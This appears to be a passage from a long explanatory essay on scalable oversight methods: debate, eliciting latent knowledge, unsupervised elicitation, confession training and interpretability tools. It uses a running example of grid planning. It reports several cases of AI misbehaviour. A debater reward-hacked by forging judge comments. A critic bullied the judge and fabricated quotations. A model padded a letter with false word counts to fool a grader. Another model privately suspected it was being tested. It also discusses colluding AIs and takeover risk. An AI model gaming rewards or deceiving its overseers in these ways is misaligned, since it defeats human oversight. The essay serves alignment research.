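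The estimates deserve some caution because they extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, the opponents were only role-playing, and AI models stood in for the people. Engels and colleagues also found that additional general ability improved overseers more than it improved their opponents in every game except the one with hidden code. In that game, more capable opponents did better because more of their malicious code worked, but the working code was no better hidden.

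The defenders can add that many of the systems in an amplification scheme would not be opponents. An assistant that only checks cable prices has little reason to deceive anyone, so a company could keep its assistants simple. Before relying on a chain of them, the grid company could measure their advantage by hiding flaws in old plans and counting how many the assistants catch. It would still have to guess how well they would catch flaws that no engineer had thought to hide.

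## Can two AIs arguing against each other show a weaker judge the truth?

The grid company can test its assistants only on flaws that its engineers think of planting. To find other flaws, the company could have a second, equally capable AI attack the plan and reward that AI for convincing the engineers. The AI that wrote the plan could reply. Irving and colleagues proposed this training method in 2018 and called it debate.

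### How a debate works

Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and the learning algorithm strengthens the winning moves. Alice and Bob are usually copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. Each can argue for either answer, and both can choose the same one.

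In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about the two places, and Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through.

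Judging one line of argument can be enough because each side attacks the other's weakest point. If Alice's case rests on a hundred claims and one is false, Bob will attack that one, and the judge can ignore the other 99. If a strong opponent finds nothing to attack, that is evidence for the whole case, including the parts the judge never saw. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

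The judge may have to check only a small part of a long calculation. Suppose Alice says that plan *A* burns 40 billion euros' worth of fuel over thirty years, according to a computer model that everyone accepts. Bob says this is wrong. Alice must then give separate totals for the first and second fifteen years. If her original total is false, then either the halves don't add up to 40 billion, which the engineer can see, or at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again. After 14 rounds they are arguing about a single day out of almost 11,000, and the engineer works out that day's fuel bill herself. If Alice told the truth, every half that Bob attacks is correct, and the engineer will find that the figure for the last day is correct too.

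### What a second adviser adds

The parallel with computer science that put learning from judgements in the class NP can be extended to debate. A single adviser can convince a careful judge of anything that has a checkable proof. For example, it can show that a cheap schedule for the power stations exists by producing one, but it can't so easily show that no cheaper schedule exists, because the judge would have to check every alternative. With two advisers, if Alice claims that her schedule is the cheapest, Bob has every reason to produce a cheaper one if it exists, so Alice wins only if she is right.

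In a longer debate, Alice needs a move that works against every reply by Bob, then an answer to each of those replies, and so on for each further round. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if longer questions get more rounds. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP. It includes working out who would win a long board game if both players played perfectly.

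The judge has to inspect only a small part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues found that for problems debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits.

These theorems assume that Alice and Bob play perfectly, which could take an impossible amount of computing, and that the judge never gets the final step wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore offer the result as an analogy. Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance,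 the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest program won 74.4 per cent of the time.

### Judges who lack the evidence, and judges who lack the skill

Debate's best results with language have come from experiments in which the judge could not see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judge was not allowed to read, although the debaters could quote from them. They compared this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 argued instead of people.

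A year later, stronger models did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in a similar game. AI judges got 48 per cent of the questions right without any help and 76 per cent with debate. Human judges improved from 60 to 88 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as Irving's claim would predict.

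The grid engineers, by contrast, have the whole plan but can't follow it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this situation by having weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics and programming, with no information hidden from the judges. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

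Consultancy is also easy to beat, since the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A fairer comparison lets the adviser argue for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), no known published test had shown any oversight method beating such an adviser with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the fairer comparison with AI judges. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The judges mostly improved by rejecting more wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal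 made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less for themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on debate. The grid company could run these tests on old schedules, but not on the redesign.

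In the largest recent study with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. They asked 507 non-experts about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The table shows how often judges picked the true statement. The AI judges in the table had no false beliefs planted in their instructions.

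| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser with an assigned side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the fall for Gemma, a small open model, is too large for that. Debate clearly helped people, though their accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Groups of people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight.

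Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when judges learn something new from it. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain. A very weak judge may also be unable to evaluate the arguments. Engineers reviewing a superhuman plan would have a great deal to learn from a debate, but they might be unable to evaluate the arguments, as Gemma may have been.

### Training by debate

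In these experiments, debate helped a judge with one decision at a time. Training repeats the debate many times, which gives both sides time to learn what fools the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that models trained to win debates made their judge 4 points more accurate. Training single advisers to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy in this way.

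A larger test came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob wrote a critique, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

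Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by adding comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments before a third of the training was over. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while the reward kept rising, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

With Bob, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap to that figure. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more. A company without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that does not get worse if training runs too long.

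Bob cheated as well. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, and accuracy collapsed, so the researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even with this limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Bob also made up quotations from Alice's work when arguing before a deliberately weakened judge. One version of the instructions told Bob to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training Bob rarely did.

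In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob can argue as hard as possible whatever the facts, like a defence lawyer. This is reasonable as long as Bob's attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right ones. But the word limit that stops Bob from bullying the judge also stops Bob from explaining a complicated flaw. Bob may be able to explain a slip in a competition problem in 150 words, but probably not how a pricing rule, a battery contract and a cold spell combine to cause a blackout.

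Another result fits poorly with the claim that lies are hard to defend. The researchers separately trained Bob with the true answers, rewarding it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob was slow to learn this, although a version trained only to classify solutions learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well.

### The flaw that neither side can find

Even a perfect judge can fail if Bob can't find the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this difficulty, now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

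Suppose Alice defends a bad plan with an argument of 1,000 plausible steps. One step is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. The engineer can check only one step, and Bob has to choose it. He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false step. Otherwise, the engineer finds nothing wrong and Alice wins. Bob can't win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because he could say that about a sound argument too.

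Such arguments are easy to build. For example, Alice could claim that a 1,000-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She could divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe. Bob could instead show the judge a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. With a grid plan, though, he may have good reason to think the plan is bad but no short way to prove it.

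This problem doesn't show up in the PSPACE theorem because the theorem assumes Bob has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. It considers questions that someone could answer by following a long procedure whose steps a person can check. In its protocols, the honest side needs only enough computing power to carry out the procedure, and it has the higher expected score even if the liar has vastly more computing power. This works because Bob can carry out the procedure too, compare his results with Alice's, and point to a step where they differ. The proofs also cover human judgements that vary at random, as long as small changes in those judgements don't change the answer much.

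This assumes that such a procedure exists and that the AI can carry it out in full. The assumption holds for the fuel bill, but it may not hold for an AI that has learned from a huge amount of data to recognise a fragile grid, much as a Go player recognises a bad position, and can't break that skill down into checkable steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with the hidden flaw more directly. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability, not find the false one. Alice then picks a probability that looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

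Suppose Bob gives each of Alice's 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To win, Alice would have to show that some step deserves more than 99.9 per cent. But if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no better estimate to offer. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

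The proof assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The 1,000-step chain isn't stable, because lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. An argument that the grid is safe if at least 600 of 1,000 substations are sound would usually be stable, since the same change lowers the expected number of sound substations by only one. Honest Alice can therefore lose when the only argument for the truth is unstable. Nobody knows how many important questions have this problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the protocol with trained language models on questions about long texts, and reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

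*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may also fail because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence. Suppose ten forecasts all find that the plan will meet demand, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one population projection, that chance could be close to 20 per cent. A judge who treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even if every statement about each forecast were true.

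### What a safety case would need

*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on the method. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

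1. Training has made the AI good at debate.
2. An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The AI stays about as honest once it is in use, because the training continues.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

The first claim could fail if the AI never tries the honest arguments that would win, so the sketch requires some guarantee that training explores enough. The sketch also requires Alice and Bob to be real opponents. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two already misaligned AIs could work together to fool the judge, so they want debate training to begin before the AIs become misaligned. The second claim depends on solving the obfuscated arguments problem and on having good enough judges. The fourth claim is plausible for research, where a company can repeat an experiment that looks wrong, but much less plausible for the grid redesign, because the country will build it only once.

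Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with short stories, doubts that even complete success with debate would solve alignment. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he rejects the argument that a truthful AI would be enough because we could ask it what to do and follow the answer. He says its proponents switch from a modest claim that is easy to defend to a much larger one.

### Mistakes that every judge makes

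The second claim in the safety case is most vulnerable to errors that judges make consistently. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 post by Irving, treats the human as a device that gives partly random answers to questions. As with a panel of raters, asking the same question repeatedly removes the random errors but not the consistent ones.

Debate can make a judge's errors matter more, because the debaters influence which question the judge ends up answering. Suppose the judge is an engineer who is wrong about one in every 1,000 questions that could end a debate. If a debate could end on any of 10,000 questions, she will get about ten of them wrong, and a dishonest debater will steer towards those. The honest debater will try to steer away from them but may not succeed.

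In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about detective stories, with one AI accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

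No single trick had a clear effect. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick would probably have less effect. But training selects arguments in a similar way, by keeping whatever sways the judge, and does so far more thoroughly.

Juries are one possible remedy. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a varied panel would be harder to exploit than one judge. Carro and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but did not help panels that used copies of one model. In the uniform panels, members who held the right answer against the majority gave it up more often than members who held a wrong one. A jury of grid engineers might behave more like the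 uniform panels if they all trained at the same two universities.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented production use of debate at leading AI companies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe DeepMind's experiment as ongoing research. They next want to try tasks with no answer key, where a stronger AI judge's verdicts would have to replace the known correct answers.

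## Can a model be made to tell us what it knows?

Debate requires the grid company's engineers to follow an argument about the plan. Their job would be much easier if they could ask the AI that wrote the plan what would happen and trust its answer. Any manager can understand the question "Will any region lose power for more than a day?" If the AI truthfully answers yes, the managers can reject the plan without learning what would cause the blackout.

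A question about outcomes covers every possible cause, including ones nobody has thought of. The managers would still have to ask about everything they care about. The AI would also have to know the answer, since even an honest AI can't warn them about an industry collapse that it didn't foresee.

A model's latent knowledge is what it has worked out internally but does not necessarily report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report this knowledge honestly. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, and their name for the problem is still used, usually shortened to ELK.

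### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses a camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted video instead, and the AI looks for actions whose predicted videos they like.

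Some actions could end with a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The video would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly get that video right without working out what the thief had done, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor.

To extract the predictor's knowledge, engineers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on simple break-ins, where people can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that location into words. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what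 a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Human label for "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a fake that nobody can detect | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label on the simple break-ins, so training on those labels doesn't favor the translator. If an undetectable fake gets into the training data, training on its wrong label penalizes the translator. It is just as hard to tell an AI that aims for good outcomes from one that aims for approval, but whether the diamond is in the vault is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit the problem to plain questions of this kind, which they think may be enough for using AI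 safely.

Christiano and colleagues also set a very strict standard for training methods. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single such case defeats the method, even if the case is unlikely. They set this standard because they worry that a method which works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

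### Setting traps for the reporter

One proposed fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer does. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, and a viewer who thinks of only three others finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer will answer that the diamond is there, contradicting the operator's label, while the direct translator will answer correctly.

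The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It can match the operator's labels as well as the translator does. If the AI later exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows, this reporter would report that the diamond is safe. The grid company would have the same problem if its best planners hid flaws in old plans, because a reporter could do well by learning to imitate those planners.

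AI assistants could teach the operator more, perhaps through debate or amplification, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this might not be enough even if those methods worked perfectly. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. A predictor could therefore learn things that the assistants could not explain to people with a reasonable amount of computing power. The reporter could then simulate a person who had learned everything the assistants could teach.

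### Preferring the simpler reporter

Another fix penalises complicated reporters without changing the labels. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only needs something like a dictionary that maps each human concept to its representation in the predictor. Since both fit the labels equally well, even a small penalty would favour the translator as long as its dictionary is short.

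A penalty on length may stop selecting the translator as predictors become more advanced. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to write down, and the translator for a predictor that represents solid objects much as people do takes 1 million. The penalty then selects the translator. But a more advanced predictor might represent only atoms and fields, so that its translator needs 50 million bits to find a diamond among them. The human simulator still takes 10 million bits, because people have not changed, so the penalty now selects the simulator. The method could therefore fail on the systems whose thinking is least like ours, which are the ones people most need to question.

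The two counterexamples show that these methods don't rule out a network learning to simulate people, but not that a real network would do so. In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a solution that works even in the worst case.

### Consistency as a sign of truth

Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across many cases, since a dishonest reporter may contradict itself. But they suspected that it could learn to look consistent. In 2022 Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, worked with three colleagues to test a related idea on real language models without using any labels.

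Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a linear probe to a network's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains linear probes with a network of three neurons. If their average activity is (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the network processes text about cats, those numbers define a direction, and activity in that direction is a sign of cats. CCS has no examples of truth to average. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "The plan is sound" and "The plan is not sound", and looks for a direction that gives them probabilities *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> with the smallest average value of

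$$\big(p_+ + p_- - 1\big)^2+\min(p_+,\,p_-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is zero when the probe gives one of them a probability of 0, so the probe is penalised for answering 50 per cent every time. A probe that detects truth would make both terms zero.

A probe can get a perfect score on the CCS formula by detecting anything that holds for exactly one statement in each pair, even if it isn't truth. For example, an engineer who has an opinion about a plan believes exactly one of the two statements about it, so a probe for what the engineer believes also gets a perfect score. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues criticised CCS and similar methods for this reason, arguing that they often find some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. The formula also doesn't show which end of the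 direction means "true", so someone has to work that out separately.

### Letting the model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a further requirement, that the labels should be predictable from each other. They start with a model that has learned only to predict text, and give it a list of claims marked true or false. If the marks follow a concept that the model has already learned, such as correct arithmetic, it can predict the mark on one claim from the others. If the marks are random, it can't. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score

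$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labels})-\text{number of contradictions}$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label on claim *x<sub>i</sub>*, *P* is the probability that the model gives that label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90 per cent, the sum is about −0.4. If it gives each one 50 per cent, the sum is about −2.8. Marking every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so ICM subtracts points for contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

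A thousand claims have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets of labels, far too many to try, so the program starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It picks the label to which the model gives the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

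ICM was tested on judging solutions to school mathematics problems, judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The figures are percentages of correct judgements.

| Task | CCS probe | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Better chatbot answer | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

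The supplied labels were correct answers on the first two tasks and one person's choice per pair on the third. ICM nearly matched the correct answers and did better than the individual choices. The result on misconceptions shows the model was not just repeating popular beliefs. It could still have been simulating well-informed people, because plenty of text corrects those misconceptions.

A test with blog posts is stronger evidence. The model was shown two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. People got this right about 60 per cent of the time. With ICM the model reached 80 per cent, the same as with correct labels, so it can't have been reproducing people's guesses. But its training data probably included many blogs whose authors mentioned their gender, and it would include nothing comparable for the redesign.

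Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, since it can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. The grid company has the opposite problem, because "a sound plan" and "a plan that engineers would call sound" may both be prominent. Labels that follow either concept would be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so a high score would not show which concept ICM had found.

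*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why ICM and related methods work. It treats them as a search for the set of behaviours to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. This protects against fitting chance patterns in a small amount of data, and the paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide to what is probable because it has learned from the largest sample of text. That is a good reason to trust ICM on subjects that people have written about accurately, but a weaker reason to trust it on a redesign unlike anything in the text.

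ICM also works at a commercial scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on the labels, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the test could not reveal faults that this model misses. People chose the three adjectives, and the researchers say that people still need to check whether the model interprets such instructions as intended.

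### Rewarding confessions

ICM gets better labels out of a model but doesn't make the model admit what it has done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training meant to do that. After the model answers a request, another message tells it to write a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

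In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for reporting its own misbehavior and lets it keep what it gained.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

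OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. That seems to be a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of broken instructions that it failed to confess would be higher. If it broke instructions in a fifth of all cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of them.

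In one experiment, a weak judge that the model could fool graded both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to cheat on the answers, and their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI suggests that a model can support a true account with evidence more easily than it can invent a false one that convinces the judge, and debate relies on a similar hope.

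This is encouraging for the grid company, which has no true labels for its redesign. If it told its AI to keep every region supplied through the winter, a confession might reveal that the AI had left the north dependent on a single line. But the judge that scores the confession can still be wrong, and training would then favour confessions that match what the judge believes. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

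Most of the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Even a perfectly honest model may be unable to describe much of what happens inside it. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic researchers who study how models work internally found in July 2026 that Claude can report on only a small, privileged set of its internal representations, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the danger to the north appeared only in the automatic part, asking Claude about it might not reveal it.

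### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can instead try to read a model's internal activity directly. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool from Anthropic called a natural language autoencoder, made of two networks. The first turns a piece of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into an English description. The second estimates the original numbers from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two networks together to make the estimates match the original numbers as closely as possible.

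Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool detected this kind of suspicion more than 5 per cent of the time. The model hardly ever expressed it in most of the 16.

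The training rewards descriptions that let the other network rebuild the numbers, which is not quite the same as rewarding true ones. The two networks could in principle develop a private code in which "a quiet winter" stands for something else. The descriptions are plausible, but people usually judge them by whether they make sense, and a description of a superhuman plan might make sense and still be wrong. If the model uses a concept that English has no word for, any short description will also leave something out.

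Earlier tools give reason for caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers made a breakthrough in 2023 by matching combinations of neurons to concepts. By 2025, different teams had produced different maps of the same model, and the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical jobs such as detecting lies. Hopes rose again in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that most neurons in large language models have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi thinks this finding is important but doesn't show that researchers will soon understand models fully. Knowing each neuron's job wouldn't by itself show whether a model's answer depends on where the diamond is or on what a viewer would believe.

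Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to their thinking.

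The grid company could use such a tool as an alarm. If the text mentioned a hidden risk while the AI was telling the board that the plan was safe, the engineers would know to investigate. A text that mentioned no risk would be only weak evidence that the plan was safe, because the tool might have missed one.

### Explaining why an answer is right

ARC wants to understand the causes of a network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. *Returning to ARC* (2026) sets out a three-step plan by Christiano, who has come back to lead the organisation. Researchers would first find a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour in training, one based on the network's computations and not just its outputs. They would then use the explanation to predict how the network will behave outside training, and finally use those predictions to design a better training signal.

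This could distinguish the two reporters. Both give the right answers in training, but the translator's answers depend on the predictor's record of where the diamond is, while the human simulator's depend on what a viewer would believe, which is correct for simple break-ins. An explanation that included the human simulator's reason for being right would also let us predict, without labeled examples, that it will fail once a thief can fool the viewer.

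Mathematicians already make mechanistic predictions. They can estimate how often a random 1,000-digit number is prime without testing any, because about one in every ln *N* numbers near *N* is prime. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is about one in 2,300. Nobody can do this for a language model. Christiano points out that people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem only by running it, because they can't work out that rate from its internal calculations.

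The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, even if it looks surprising. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every such surprise they have studied. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Learning algorithms find behaviours far too complex for people to analyse by hand, so ARC hopes that similar algorithms can also find the explanations. Christiano thinks this second assumption is less likely than not to be true.

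In the published version of Christiano's November 2026 lectures, Christiano and Wiblin present ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. In October Christiano told reporters that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10 per cent than 50 per cent, according to BetaKit. *Returning to ARC* also gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The 50 per cent estimate from 2021 was the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at all, not the chance that ARC would find one in time.

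Christiano still thinks the work is worth doing, since success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Because the odds are low, the expected benefit of ARC's next few years of work is small, roughly equal to cutting that risk from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the bets are going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

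## Can AI do the alignment research that people cannot?

ARC is relying on a small group of people to solve the problem before AI overtakes them. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do much of this research. They plan to train an AI that is about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that it is trustworthy, and have many copies of it work out how to align more capable successors. The copies, rather than the grid company, would then devise a way to supervise the company's AI planner, and people would have to decide whether to believe that it works.

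### The plan since 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI gave the team four years and 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They planned to train the AI researcher using AI-assisted evaluation and generalisation, then search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether their tests caught the misalignment. In an interview the same month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would then ask the AI researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

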